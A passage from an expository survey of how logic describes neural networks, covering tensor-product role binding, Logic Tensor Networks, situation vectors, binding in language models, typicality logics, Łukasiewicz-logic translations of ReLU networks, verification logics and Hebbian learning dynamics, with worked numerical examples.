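The first column is the plain sum Ann + Bob, which is (3, 4) for both sentences, so it can't be used to distinguish them. The second column is the seer minus the seen, so it changes sign when Ann and Bob swap places.

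To find who fills a role, one multiplies each row by the role vector, entry by entry, and adds the products. For "Ann sees Bob" and the role of seer, the rows give 3 + 1 = 4 and 4 − 2 = 2. Dividing by 2, the squared length of the role vector, gives (2, 1), which is Ann. The role of seen gives 3 − 1 = 2 and 4 + 2 = 6, and dividing by 2 again gives (1, 3), which is Bob. This method works because the two role vectors are at right angles. A slightly more general procedure recovers the fillers exactly whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others.

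Only two roles can be independent in two dimensions. If the verb is the vector (4, 0) and its role is (1, 0), adding it changes the first row of "Ann sees Bob" from 3, 1 to 7, 1. Retrieving the seer then gives (4, 1), which is Ann plus half of the verb. A third dimension for roles removes this interference. Embedded clauses need more entries, because in "Cal knows that Ann sees Bob" a whole table becomes a filler, and each further level of embedding multiplies the number of entries again.

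Tensor products provide part of the systematicity required, because any filler can combine with any role. They give each sentence a distinct vector, but they do not specify when the sentence is true or what follows from it, which a model-theoretic semantics must also do.

### Names as vectors, predicates as functions

In Logic Tensor Networks, which Samy Badreddine and colleagues described in 2022, a name denotes a vector, and a predicate denotes a function from vectors to a degree of truth between 0 and 1. A neural network computes this function. For example, let sees(x, y) = σ(2x₁ − 2y₁), where x₁ and y₁ are the first entries of the two vectors and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number into that range. With the vectors above, sees(Ann, Bob) is σ(2) ≈ 0.88 and sees(Bob, Ann) is σ(−2) ≈ 0.12. Order matters because the two arguments have different weights. With this function, both sentences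 could never be true together, so in practice a predicate needs a network with hidden neurons.

A quantifier combines the degrees of truth for the individuals in a batch, a small sample from the data. For example, the formula ∀x (sees(x, Bob) → waves(x)) means "whoever sees Bob waves". If sees(x, Bob) has degree s and waves(x) has degree w for a person x, one common rule gives the implication the degree 1 − s(1 − w).

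| Person | Sees Bob | Waves | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| Dee | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| Eve | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.93 |
| Finn | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.28 |

The average is 0.755, although Finn probably sees Bob and doesn't wave. A strict reading of "every" would use the lowest value, 0.28. But training on the lowest value would adjust the networks based only on Finn, while averaging lets every person in the batch influence the training loss.

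A plain average would also make "everyone waves" and "someone waves" equally true, at 0.55. Logic Tensor Networks therefore use power means. For "some", the degree of truth is the square root of the average squared degree, or 0.63. For "every", it is 1 minus the square root of the average squared shortfall from 1, or 0.46. Higher powers move "some" towards the largest degree and "every" towards the smallest. With squares, "whoever sees Bob waves" has degree 0.63.

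These quantifiers are approximate in two ways. First, they tolerate exceptions. If 99 people score 1 and one scores 0, the average is 0.99, and "everyone" is nearly true. In first-order logic a universal formula entails each of its instances, but a degree of 0.99 doesn't guarantee that the formula holds for any particular person. Only a degree of exactly 1 does, and only for people in the batch. Second, the average covers only the individuals in the batch, so another batch may give a different value.

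Infinite domains can't be checked one individual at a time. *NeSyCat*, by Schellhorn and Mossakowski, outlines a way to extend these quantifiers to such domains using probability spaces. The average then weights each individual by its probability, so exceptions with total probability zero don't lower it. Averaging can therefore ignore exceptions, whereas treating "every" as one long "and" of independent events can give a result near zero even when the formula is very likely to hold for each individual. If the formula has probability 0.99 for each of 1,000 people, the product is about 0.00004.

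Logic Tensor Networks that can evaluate "Ann sees Bob" can also evaluate "Bob sees Ann". But the designer writes the formula and assigns each vector to an argument place, so the binding is symbolic from the start and the neural networks supply only the degrees of truth. This approach is useful engineering, but it does not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of how a network could do the binding without a symbol system.

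### Sentences as vectors over situations

Frank, Haselager and van Rooij (2009), in *Connectionist semantic systematicity*, present a network that they say understands sentences without implementing a symbol system. It learns to turn a sentence into a situation vector, which records the situations of a small artificial world in which the sentence is true. In a world with six equally likely situations, the vectors might be these:

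| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann sees Bob | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob sees Ann | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The lamp is on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann waves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ann is asleep | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"Ann sees Bob" and "Bob sees Ann" have different vectors because they are true in different situations, so the vectors don't have to encode roles. The connectives keep their usual meanings, as they do with sets of states. "Not" swaps zeros and ones, and "and" multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

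The vectors can also be used for inference. The lamp is on in four of the six situations, including all three where Ann sees Bob, so learning that she sees him raises the probability of "the lamp is on" from 2/3 to 1. Frank and colleagues measure such changes with a comprehension score, which is the change in probability divided by the largest possible change in that direction, with a minus sign for decreases. Given "Ann sees Bob", "the lamp is on" scores 1, "Ann waves" scores (2/3 − 1/2)/(1/2) = 1/3, "Bob sees Ann" scores 0 and "Ann is asleep" scores −1. The vectors represent logical consequences in the same way as consequences that hold only in this world, such as the lamp being on when Ann sees Bob.

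Frank and colleagues sampled 25,000 situations from their world and compressed the resulting vectors to 150 numbers each. They had to fix the atoms in advance, so the vectors still require the same long list of atoms as a sentence-by-sentence assignment. Any systematicity has to come from the network, which must produce the right vector for a sentence that wasn't in its training data.

### Testing networks on sentences they have not seen

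Brasoveanu and Dotlačil (2026), in *The Learnability of Model-Theoretic Interpretation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks*, extended this experiment to newer architectures and raised the number of test sentences from about 80 to about 350. Their 2025 slides of the same title describe the set-up for an earlier, smaller run. The world contains three people (Charlie, Heidi and Sophia), three games, three toys and four locations, which yield 44 atomic propositions. Each network trained on about 6,500 sentences, with four types of sentence held out.

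| Test | Example held out | What is new | Truth conditions seen in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Charlie plays soccer | The combination of words; synonyms such as "boy" and "football" express the same event | Yes |
| Sentence | Charlie beats Heidi | The pair of people with "beats" or "loses to" | Yes |
| Complex event | Chess played outside | The combination of game and place | No, only those of each part |
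| Basic event | Charlie plays with the doll | The combination of person and toy | No |

A second split held out other combinations, such as Charlie with the ball, and included in its training set those the first had held out, so the results don't depend on one choice of sentences.

A network must do more than score highly on the right event to pass, so Brasoveanu and Dotlačil calculate its advantage by subtracting the comprehension score of competing events from that of the described event. Suppose a network has learned from "Charlie beats Heidi" only that somebody wins and somebody loses. It might raise the probability that Charlie wins from 0.2 to 0.4, which scores 0.25, but it would do the same for Heidi. The competing events here are that Heidi or Sophia wins or that Charlie or Sophia loses, and the network's advantage would be zero. A positive advantage shows that a network scores the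 described event higher than the competing ones, but not that it has recovered the full meaning.

The 2025 run compared four architectures of about 66,000 parameters each. Two were recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and carry a state forward. These were a simple recurrent network and an LSTM, which has gates that control how much of the old state it keeps. The other two were two-layer transformers with different encodings of word position. Training each architecture with two kinds of target, two splits and five random starts produced 80 networks. The 2026 study trained 140 networks of seven architectures, including the GRU, another gated recurrent network.

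On the easy tests, architectures of equal capacity performed similarly. On the basic-event test, the hardest, the gated recurrent networks did significantly better than the transformers, but the simple recurrent network did not. Brasoveanu and Dotlačil conclude that gating is a critical factor. Sentences with more modifiers were also harder.

For some networks, Brasoveanu and Dotlačil added 150 numbers encoding information about entities to the 150 truth-conditional numbers in the training target. This significantly improved basic-event scores in most architectures, most of all in the gated ones, even though the scores used only the truth-conditional numbers. The researchers take this as support for the role that formal semantics gives to entities.

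The ranking of architectures may not carry over to large language models, which are transformers with billions of parameters, trained on far more data. *On Learning Interpreted Languages with Recurrent Models* found that gated networks (LSTMs and GRUs) generalise well to compositional interpretation only with a well-paced curriculum, extensive data and left-to-right composition.

The artificial world also makes binding easier. "Charlie beats Heidi" denotes "Charlie wins and Heidi loses", which contains no two-place relation. This works as long as there is only one match at a time. With a fourth person, Max, "Charlie beats Heidi and Sophia beats Max" would have the same winners and losers as "Charlie beats Max and Sophia beats Heidi". The world would need an atom for each pair of opponents to distinguish the two.

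### Binding in language models

Situation vectors don't transfer directly to a language model, because nobody has a complete list of the atoms that ordinary text can express or a representative sample of the situations it describes. Logic Tensor Networks would need a vector for each individual and training examples for each predicate. Tensor products require less, because an experimenter can guess the fillers and roles in a set of sentences and test whether the network's existing activations have that structure.

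McCoy and colleagues do this with their DISCOVER method. They fit filler and role vectors, along with a linear transformation, so that the tensor products approximate the network's own vectors as closely as possible. They then replace the network's vectors with these approximations and check whether the network still gives correct answers. In small recurrent networks that reverse lists of letters, the replacement worked in at least 99.98% of cases when each role encoded a letter's position from both ends. It worked poorly when all letters had the same role, which amounts to the plain sum. For networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where input order is irrelevant, a single role was enough.

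McCoy and colleagues found similar structure in seven language models and studied one of them, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, in detail. On six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and English grammar, they replaced the model's vectors for the varying parts of the input in every layer. With roles designed for each task, average accuracy was at most 2.36% below the model's own.

McCoy and colleagues also edited single bindings. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a modifier of the object and added the one for "polite" as a modifier of the subject. The model then answered as if the economists were polite. Edits that moved an adjective like this succeeded 98% of the time, and edits that moved a letter between two variables' lists in a Python program succeeded 95% of the time. The average over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%. To replace one word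 with another, they usually needed to edit only the vectors at that word's position. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well unless they also edited the vectors of other words, which suggests that information about structure is spread across more positions than information about word identity.

A network could pass these tests with an unrelated vector for every pair, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues fitted the tensor products without some of the pairs, then tested on examples that contained those pairs. Without systematic binding, one could only guess how to assign n leftover words to n places, with a 1/n! chance of being right, or one in six for three words. The fitted vectors did substantially better than chance in almost every case, though not on GPT-OSS's arithmetic.

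The evidence comes from short, templated inputs, and the experimenters chose the roles. A good fit doesn't show that the network computes tensor products, because many other binding schemes are special cases of the fitted equation. The equation also treats quantifiers as words in positions. GPT-OSS correctly identifies which conclusion follows from premises such as "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters" 76% of the time. The fitted vectors preserve that accuracy, but they encode the positions of "all" and "no" rather than the individuals these quantifiers range over.

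A network might also bind by reference, marking related items with the same tag. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) discusses the proposal that language models use "ID" vectors for this. In "Ann lives in Oslo and Bob lives in Lima", one arbitrary tag would mark both Ann and Oslo, and another would mark both Bob and Lima. A tag has no meaning apart from the items it links, so a search for neurons or directions that stand for concepts could miss it.

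McCoy and colleagues take a middle position in the debate that Fodor and Pylyshyn began, interpreting their results as showing that networks approximate symbol systems without implementing them exactly. In one experiment, a separate decoder learned to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's vectors at the final full stop. It reconstructed 71% of sentences correctly from the model's own vectors and 96% from the fitted tensor products, as though the fit had removed noise from an underlying symbolic structure.

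Systematic vectors don't guarantee systematic behaviour. McCoy and colleagues cite work in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it appeared as an object. They suggest that training may give a network well-structured vectors only for the combinations in its training data.

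## Handling graded activations, and writing a whole network as a formula

The simplest way to apply two-valued formulas to graded activations is to choose a cut-off and count a neuron as on when its activation is above the cut-off. Suppose a neuron for "bird" has activation 0.9 on a photograph of a robin, 0.6 on a penguin, 0.4 on a bat and 0.1 on a stone. The photographs also have labels for which ones show penguins and which show things that fly.

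| Cut-off | Counted as birds | "Every bird flies" | "Every penguin is a bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | robin | true | false |
| 0.5 | robin, penguin | false | true |
| 0.3 | robin, penguin, bat | false | true |

No cut-off makes both statements true, because any cut-off low enough to count the penguin as a bird also makes it a bird that doesn't fly. A cut-off of 0.5 also discards the difference between 0.9 and 0.6, which could have marked the robin as a typical bird and the penguin as an exception.

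Logicians have dealt with graded activations in two ways. Some keep a formula for each neuron but let it be true to a degree. Others write a formula for the function that the whole network computes.

### Ranking inputs by typicality

Giordano and Theseider Dupré take the first approach in *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics*. They use a description logic, a type of logic for sorting individuals into concepts. The individuals are the inputs the network has received so far, and every neuron, including hidden ones, has its own concept. An input belongs to a concept to the degree that the concept's neuron is active on it. If the network has cycles, they assume that it reaches a stable state for each input.

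An operator T selects the typical members of a concept. T(bird) contains the inputs on which the bird neuron is most active. The formula T(bird) ⊑ flies means "typical birds fly", and its degree of truth is the lowest activation of the flight neuron on those inputs.

For example, with the same weights but graded activations, the bird network computes f = σ(b − 2p), where σ is the S-shaped function used above for "sees". Suppose it receives two photographs.

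| Photograph | b | p | b − 2p | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Penguin | 0.8 | 0.9 | −1.0 | 0.27 |

The robin is the typical bird, so "typical birds fly" has degree 0.67. "Typical penguins fly" has degree only 0.27, while "typical penguins are birds" has degree 0.8. If "not" subtracts a degree from 1, "typical penguins don't fly" has degree 0.73. The rule about birds can therefore coexist with its exception without a cut-off.

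Unlike the on/off conditional bird ⇒ flies, this result depends on the collection of photographs. If we add a sharper picture of a penguin with b = 0.95 and p = 0.9, that picture becomes the most typical bird and the degree of "typical birds fly" drops to 0.30. The input that activates a neuron most may not be one that people would call typical.

Giordano and Theseider Dupré also give a two-valued version, which does need a cut-off. They set it at 0 and mention 0.5 as an alternative. Since σ never reaches 0, a cut-off of 0 would classify both photographs as birds, penguins and fliers, so "typical penguins fly" would be true, whereas it is false at 0.5.

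The two-valued version also combines the rankings for a chosen set of concepts. One input is preferred to another if it is at least as typical for every concept in the set and more typical for at least one. With all three concepts in the set, neither of the two original photographs is preferred, because the robin is more typical as a bird and the penguin is more typical as a penguin. Both therefore count as typical birds, and "typical birds fly" is false at a cut-off of 0.5, but it is true if the set contains only "bird". The graded version doesn't require choosing a set of concepts, because it ranks birds only by how active the bird neuron is.

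### Reading the weights as conditionals

So far the conditionals describe how the network responds to certain inputs. Giordano and Theseider Dupré also read a knowledge base directly from the weights. A connection from neuron j to neuron k becomes the conditional "typical k's are j's", with the connection's weight. The bird network gives two:

- T(flies) ⊑ bird, with weight 1
- T(flies) ⊑ penguin, with weight −2

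These conditionals run in the opposite direction to the spread of activation. They list what counts for and against something being a typical flier, so a negative weight makes a conditional implausible. An input's score is the sum of the weights, each multiplied by the degree to which the input belongs to the concept on the right of that conditional. The robin scores 0.7 and the penguin −1.0.

An interpretation is coherent if these scores rank the inputs in the same order as their degrees of membership. Giordano and Theseider Dupré prove that a network's own activations form a coherent model of its weighted conditionals if every activation function is strictly increasing and its values are above 0 and at most 1.

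The proof is short because the score is the total input to the neuron, and an increasing function preserves order. The theorem therefore holds whatever the network has learned and, like the laws for on/off networks, whatever its neurons represent.

Coherence also doesn't determine the activation values. If f were σ(5(b − 2p)), the robin would still rank above the penguin and the conditionals would be the same, but "typical birds fly" would have degree 0.97. *Complexity and scalability of defeasible reasoning in many-valued weighted knowledge bases* (Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2023) uses a stricter condition, which requires each degree of membership to equal the activation function applied to the score. It also allows activation functions with flat stretches, which the original theorem excludes.

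Some of the rules for on/off networks also hold for graded activations. *On the KLM properties of a fuzzy DL with Typicality* (2021) finds that most of the rules proposed by Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor hold for graded typicality, depending on how one restates them for degrees of truth.

### Checking typicality by computer

Checking a conditional on a finite set of inputs is straightforward. One records the activations, finds the inputs with the highest value for the first concept and looks up their values for the second. Giordano and Theseider Dupré suggest testing hidden neurons this way too. Their example is Geoffrey Hinton's network for family relationships, which has a hidden neuron that represents whether a person is old. One could test whether an old person's husband is typically old in the network. They add that the meaning of a hidden neuron is usually unknown.

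It is harder to determine whether a conditional follows from the weights for every possible input. This kind of question is undecidable for fuzzy description logics in general, so no algorithm can answer every instance. Alviano and colleagues therefore allow only the degrees 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. To check whether typical Cs are Ds to a given degree, their algorithm finds the highest degree that C reaches in any possible state, then checks that no state where C reaches that degree violates the conditional.

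For the bird network, let the degrees be 0, ½ and 1, and let f be b − 2p, with negative values replaced by 0. There are nine possible inputs. Neuron f reaches 1 only when b is 1 and p is 0, so typical fliers are birds and not penguins. But "typical birds fly" does not follow, because b is 1 in three inputs, and in two of them p is ½ or 1, which makes f 0. The on/off network avoided this because propagation kept p off unless the premise included it.

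The algorithm needs at most 2n searches, which can all run in parallel, and each is about as hard as checking whether a propositional formula is satisfiable. Alviano and colleagues prove that the problem is complete for the corresponding complexity class, so a fundamentally easier method is unlikely.

An earlier program, described in *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks* (2022), checked properties of trained multilayer perceptrons as a proof of concept. It used answer set programming, which searches for solutions to a set of logical rules. Alviano and colleagues say it could handle only small knowledge bases. Their later encodings handle larger search spaces, but they tested these encodings on synthetic knowledge bases.

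### A logic whose formulas are clipped sums

The second approach starts with Łukasiewicz logic, whose connectives do the arithmetic of a neuron. Its truth values range from 0 to 1. *Neural Networks into Łukasiewicz Logic, with Applications to Formal Verification* (Preto and Finger, 2026) defines the connectives as follows.

| Formula | Value | With only 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ¬x | 1 − x | not x |
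| x ⊕ y | min(1, x + y) | x or y |
| x ⊙ y | max(0, x + y − 1) | x and y |
| x → y | min(1, 1 − x + y) | if x then y |
| x ⊖ y | max(0, x − y) | x and not y |

Suppose the flight neuron computes b − 2p and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Its output is the value of bird ⊖ (penguin ⊕ penguin). "Penguin" appears twice because its weight is −2. The robin's photograph gives 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the penguin's gives 0.8 − 1, which is clipped to 0. If the inputs are only 0 or 1, the formula reduces to "bird and not penguin".

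Other sums need more care because each connective clips its result immediately. Take a neuron that computes x + y − z and clips only at the end. If all three inputs are 0.8, its output is 0.8. But (x ⊕ y) ⊖ z gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, because ⊕ has already cut 1.6 down to 1. Subtracting first doesn't solve the problem either. With x = 0.2, y = 0.8 and z = 0.9, the output should be 0.1, whereas (x ⊖ z) ⊕ y gives 0.8. The correct formula is:

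((x ⊖ z) ⊕ y) ⊙ (z → x)

The first subtraction discards the amount by which z exceeds x, and the last part restores it. In the second example that amount is 0.3, and 0.8 ⊙ 0.3 = 0.1. Repeating this construction gives a formula for any clipped sum with whole-number weights and bias.

In 1951, Robert McNaughton proved that Łukasiewicz formulas express exactly the continuous functions that have inputs and outputs between 0 and 1 and consist of finitely many linear pieces with integer coefficients.

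### Fractional weights and unbounded activations

Trained networks rarely have whole-number weights. One solution is to add connectives that divide by 2, 3 and so on, which gives Rational Łukasiewicz logic. Preto and Finger instead keep standard Łukasiewicz logic and add side conditions. They can fix an atom Z at ½ by requiring Z ↔ ¬Z to be fully true. This formula is a contradiction in classical logic, but here it is fully true when Z equals 1 − Z. Similarly, Z ↔ ¬(Z ⊕ Z) fixes Z at ⅓.

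With such additions, the formulas match a common kind of network, in which the hidden neurons use ReLU and the outputs are clipped to the range from 0 to 1. ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so hidden activations can exceed 1, but the function from inputs to outputs is still piecewise linear.

In *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen (2026) drop the restriction on inputs and outputs as well. They consider fully connected feed-forward networks with ReLU and rational weights, in which activations can be any real numbers. They prove that these networks have the same expressive power as Rational Pavelka logic, which is Łukasiewicz logic with an added constant for every rational truth value between 0 and 1.

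The formula reproduces the network's arithmetic on a new scale rather than its original values. For each whole number k, Heiman and colleagues map the interval from −k to k onto the interval from 0 to 1. With k = 10, an activation of 4 becomes (4 + 10)/20 = 0.7.

According to Heiman and colleagues, logicians had treated the truth constants mainly as a technical device, whereas here they correspond to weights and biases. No similar result is possible for plain Łukasiewicz logic. One limitation is that no plain formula can have the constant value 0.3, because every connective returns 0 or 1 when all the atoms are 0 or 1.

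Two-valued logic can also describe graded activations, because a computer stores each one as a string of bits and a formula can describe the bits individually. Heiman and colleagues cite earlier work in which Ahvonen, Heiman and Kuusisto matched recurrent networks that use floating-point numbers with a two-valued logic called Boolean Network Logic. But a single bit of an activation is even less likely than a whole neuron to represent a concept such as "bird".

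### How large the formula gets

An exact formula can be much larger than the network. The formula (x ⊕ x) ∧ ¬(x ⊙ x), where ∧ takes the smaller of two values, rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and then falls back to 0. Two ReLU neurons can compute this function, as 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

Feeding the output back through the same function doubles the number of linear pieces. Ten such layers use 20 hidden neurons and produce a function with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces. The atom x appears four times in the formula for one layer, so combining all ten layers into one formula by repeated substitution produces 4¹⁰, or about a million, occurrences of x.

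Preto and Finger's current translation first lists every linear piece with the region where it applies, and this list can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. They plan to replace this step with a direct translation that follows the structure of the network and grows only polynomially.

Naming each layer's output can keep a formula short. In the example, y₁ would stand for the formula applied to x, y₂ for the same formula applied to y₁, and so on for ten lines. But this description copies the network, as the translation into logic programs did, and is no easier to read than the list of weights.

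### Graph networks and transformers

Other results compare whole architectures with logics. A graph network computes values for each node of a graph by repeatedly combining the node's values with those of its neighbours. If the nodes are people and the links are friendships, a neuron can count Ann's friends who are waving, subtract 1 and clip the result to between 0 and 1. The output is 1 if at least two friends are waving and 0 otherwise, so the neuron computes the counting quantifier "at least two".

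d'Avila Garcez and Odense list certain graph networks as equivalent to first-order logic with two variables and counting quantifiers. This is too strong. As Heiman and colleagues report, Barceló and colleagues proved that every property expressible in this logic can be computed by a graph network with a global readout, a step that gives each node a summary of the whole graph. Hauke and Wałęga later showed that the converse is false.

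Barceló and colleagues also found that, among the properties first-order logic can express, graph networks can detect exactly those expressible in graded modal logic, which counts only among neighbours. The restriction to first-order properties matters because a graph network can also compare two sums, and so detect that more of Ann's friends wave than don't. No first-order formula can express that property for groups of every size.

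d'Avila Garcez and Odense also list transformers as equivalent to first-order logic with majority quantifiers such as "more than half of the positions". The connection comes from attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions in a text. If it gives all positions equal weight, it computes an average. When three of five words are "yes", the average is 0.6, and checking whether it exceeds ½ amounts to a majority quantifier.

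The equivalence sign is again too strong, because Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 theorem translates transformers into such formulas but does not provide a transformer for every formula. The theorem also assumes limited precision, with the number of bits per value growing as the logarithm of the text's length.

These theorems establish which properties an architecture can or cannot compute. d'Avila Garcez and Odense point out that even a proof of a one-to-one match may not provide a way to translate a particular network. Also, the atoms in these logics describe the input, such as a node's label or the word at a position, rather than the neurons inside the network.

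### Formulas for verification

For some purposes, a description of a network's inputs and outputs is enough. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) presents neural network logic (NNL), which combines linear arithmetic over the real numbers with formulas of the form N(x) = y, meaning that network N outputs y on input x. NNL can express fairness, for instance by requiring that two loan applicants who differ only in gender receive the same decision. It can also express robustness, which requires that small changes to an input don't change its classification.

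The clipped flight neuron gives a small example of a robustness check. Suppose an output of at least ½ counts as "flies", and b and p may each change by up to 0.1. The sum b − 2p can then fall by at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so any output of 0.8 or more stays at ½ or above. An output of 0.7 can fall below ½. For example, the robin has b = 0.9 and p = 0.1, which gives 0.7, and changing these to 0.8 and 0.2 reduces the output to 0.4.

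For larger networks, an algorithm has to do this reasoning. Bollig translates each ReLU neuron into the statement that there is a number z equal to the neuron's total input, and the output is 0 if z is at most 0 and z otherwise. The translation takes polynomial time, and an algorithm can decide whether a ReLU network satisfies any given NNL specification. Finding an input that violates a property such as robustness is NP-complete, so the time needed may grow exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case.

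Nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide NNL's formulas if the logic allows the smooth activation function σ and two related functions alongside ReLU. This question is equivalent to an open problem, posed by Alfred Tarski, about arithmetic with exponentials. The theorem on typicality, by contrast, covers σ but not ReLU, because ReLU is flat for negative inputs and has no upper limit.

NNL can't express that a network recognises birds correctly, because that would require a formula specifying which arrangements of pixels show a bird. Bollig, using the example of cats and dogs, remarks that anyone who could write such a formula would probably not need the network.

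### What happens to the inner neurons

In Bollig's translation, hidden activations appear only as existentially quantified numbers, which the specification doesn't name or connect to concepts. *Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2024) compares such black-box languages with a white-box language, which treats the network as a weighted graph and can refer to individual neurons. A white-box query can find the hidden neurons that hardly affect the output on a given input. The white-box language would also distinguish the earlier networks A and B, which made the same inferences in different ways.

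Grohe and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, the white-box language, which has access to the neurons, can express every black-box query that uses only linear arithmetic. If the number of layers isn't fixed, the white-box language can't express any non-trivial query that depends only on the function the network computes.

Even the white-box language refers to neurons by their connections and weights, and someone still has to determine what they represent. A formula for the whole function isn't enough to determine this. One of Bollig's example networks uses three hidden neurons to compute the larger of two numbers as ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y). Swapping x and y gives another network with the same output for every input, but the hidden neuron that measured how far x exceeds y now measures how far y exceeds x. The formula x ∨ y, whose value is the larger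 of the two numbers, describes both networks exactly.

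## Following the formulas through learning

The conditionals so far describe a network with fixed weights, but training changes the weights. Dynamic logic can describe such changes with formulas of the form [φ]ψ, which are true now if ψ is true after a certain action. In dynamic epistemic logic, the action is somebody learning φ. Kisby and colleagues applied this to networks in 2022, in a logic where [φ]ψ is true of a network if ψ is true of the network that results from training it on φ. For example, [bird](penguin ⇒ flies) means that the network will infer that penguins fly after training on birds.

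### Hebb's rule

The meaning of [φ] depends on how training changes the weights. Kisby and colleagues chose Hebb's rule, which dates from 1949 and is often summarised as "neurons that fire together wire together". In its simplest form, an update on a set of neurons S has two steps:

1. Propagate S through the network.
2. Add the learning rate, η, to the weight of every connection between two neurons in Prop(S), and leave all other weights alone.

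The rule uses no labels, corrects no errors and never lowers a weight. The denotations of atoms are fixed by definition, so "bird" denotes {b} before and after training.

### Two principles from 2022

The 2022 logic describes single updates. Some of its laws follow directly from the definitions. For instance, training on φ has the same effect as training on Prop(φ), because both activate the same neurons. The two laws that Kisby and colleagues consider most important concern the effect of training on propagation. For atoms φ and ψ, they amount to this:

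- **No surprises:** whatever the network inferred from ψ before training on φ, it still infers afterwards.
- **Typicality preservation:** whatever the network infers from ψ after training on φ, it already inferred from ψ or from φ.

Both laws hold in any network with only one layer above the input, such as the bird network. An update there can only raise the sum arriving at a neuron, and only if φ already switches that neuron on. Both laws can fail in deeper networks, and the example in the 2022 paper violates "no surprises". Kisby and colleagues nevertheless state the laws for all on/off feed-forward networks, and their 2024 paper still describes the 2022 axioms as sound.

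In that example, a network classifies animals as flying or not. It has one input neuron each for birds, black-and-white colouring, orcas, zebras and pandas, and two hidden neurons, u and v. The bird neuron switches on u, which excites the flight neuron with weight 2, while v inhibits the flight neuron with weight −2. All thresholds are 1. "Penguin" denotes the bird neuron and the colour neuron together, and at first the network wrongly infers that penguins fly.

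Kisby and colleagues then train the network on an orca, a zebra and a panda, once each, with a learning rate of 1. Each animal activates both the colour neuron and v, so each update strengthens the connection between them.

| Trained on | Weight from colour to v | Flight neuron, given "penguin" |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | −2 | on |
| orca | −1 | on |
| orca, zebra | 0 | on |
| orca, zebra, panda | 1 | off |

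After the third update, "penguin" activates v as well as u, and the flight neuron receives 2 − 2 = 0. The network still infers that birds fly, since "bird" alone doesn't activate v. It has learned an exception without being shown a penguin, but dropping its earlier conclusion that penguins fly violates "no surprises".

The correct answer about penguins is partly luck. This coding also represents a puffin as just a black-and-white bird, so the network now infers that puffins don't fly either.

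"Typicality preservation" fails even without inhibition. Suppose a network has neurons for smoke, fire, indoors and alarm. Smoke connects to fire with weight 0, and fire and indoors each connect to alarm with weight 0.5. Before learning, neither "smoke and fire" nor "smoke and indoors" sets off the alarm. One update on "smoke and fire" raises the weight from smoke to fire to 1. After that, "smoke and indoors" switches on fire, and fire and indoors together switch on the alarm.

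### Repeating the update until nothing changes

In 2024, Schultz Kisby and colleagues replaced the single update with repeated updates on the same set, stopping when further updates no longer change what any input propagates to. Prop has then reached a fixed point, though further updates could still increase the weights. From here on, [φ] refers to this repeated training.

Training the three-neuron network on "bird" with a learning rate of 1 adds 1 to the weight from b to f at each update, because "bird" propagates to {b, f}. The weight from p to f stays at −2.

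| Updates | Weight from b to f | Sum at f, given {b, p} | Penguins fly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | no |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | yes |

After two updates, the network extends the rule about birds to penguins and infers that they fly. Later updates change nothing in Prop. Under the 2022 clauses, it also still infers that penguins don't fly, because ¬flies denotes {b, p}.

Schultz Kisby and colleagues use a similar example on their poster, with the comment "Learning wrecks the model!" Their network starts with the right beliefs about birds and penguins, then repeatedly observes puffins. Puffins share enough features with penguins that the network comes to believe that penguins fly.

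More training can't repair the damage. Before the exception was lost, training on penguins would have had no effect, because b and p aren't connected and f was off. Now f is on whenever the input is a penguin, so each update also raises the weight from p to f. After three such updates that weight is 1, and p alone switches on f.

Schultz Kisby and colleagues give a number of updates that is always sufficient:

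(t − |N| · m) / η, rounded up, and at least 1

Here t is the threshold, |N| is the number of neurons, and m is the lowest total of negative weights arriving at any one neuron. The bird network has t = 1, |N| = 3 and m = −2, so the formula gives 1 + 6 = 7 updates, though only two were needed. The bound is loose because m already includes all the inhibition that a single neuron can receive. It would still hold without the factor |N|, which would reduce it to three updates.

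### The reduction theorem

The main result of the 2024 paper makes it possible to calculate the outcome of repeated training without doing any. Let Prop\* be propagation after repeated training on A. Then for every input B:

Prop\*(B) = Prop(B ∪ (Prop(A) ∩ Reach(Prop(A) ∩ Prop(B))))

Everything on the right refers to the untrained network. Reach(S) contains S and every neuron that can be reached from it by following connections forwards, whatever their weights. A connection of weight 0 or −2 counts as much as one of weight 3. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

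- Prop(A) ∩ Prop(B) is where B's activity meets the trained pattern.
- Reach adds everything downstream of the meeting point.
- Intersecting the result with Prop(A) keeps only neurons in the trained pattern, since training strengthens only the connections between them.
- The outer Prop starts from B and these neurons and spreads activation through the rest of the network.

For the bird network, A is {b} and B is {b, p}.

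| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Prop(A) | {b, f} |
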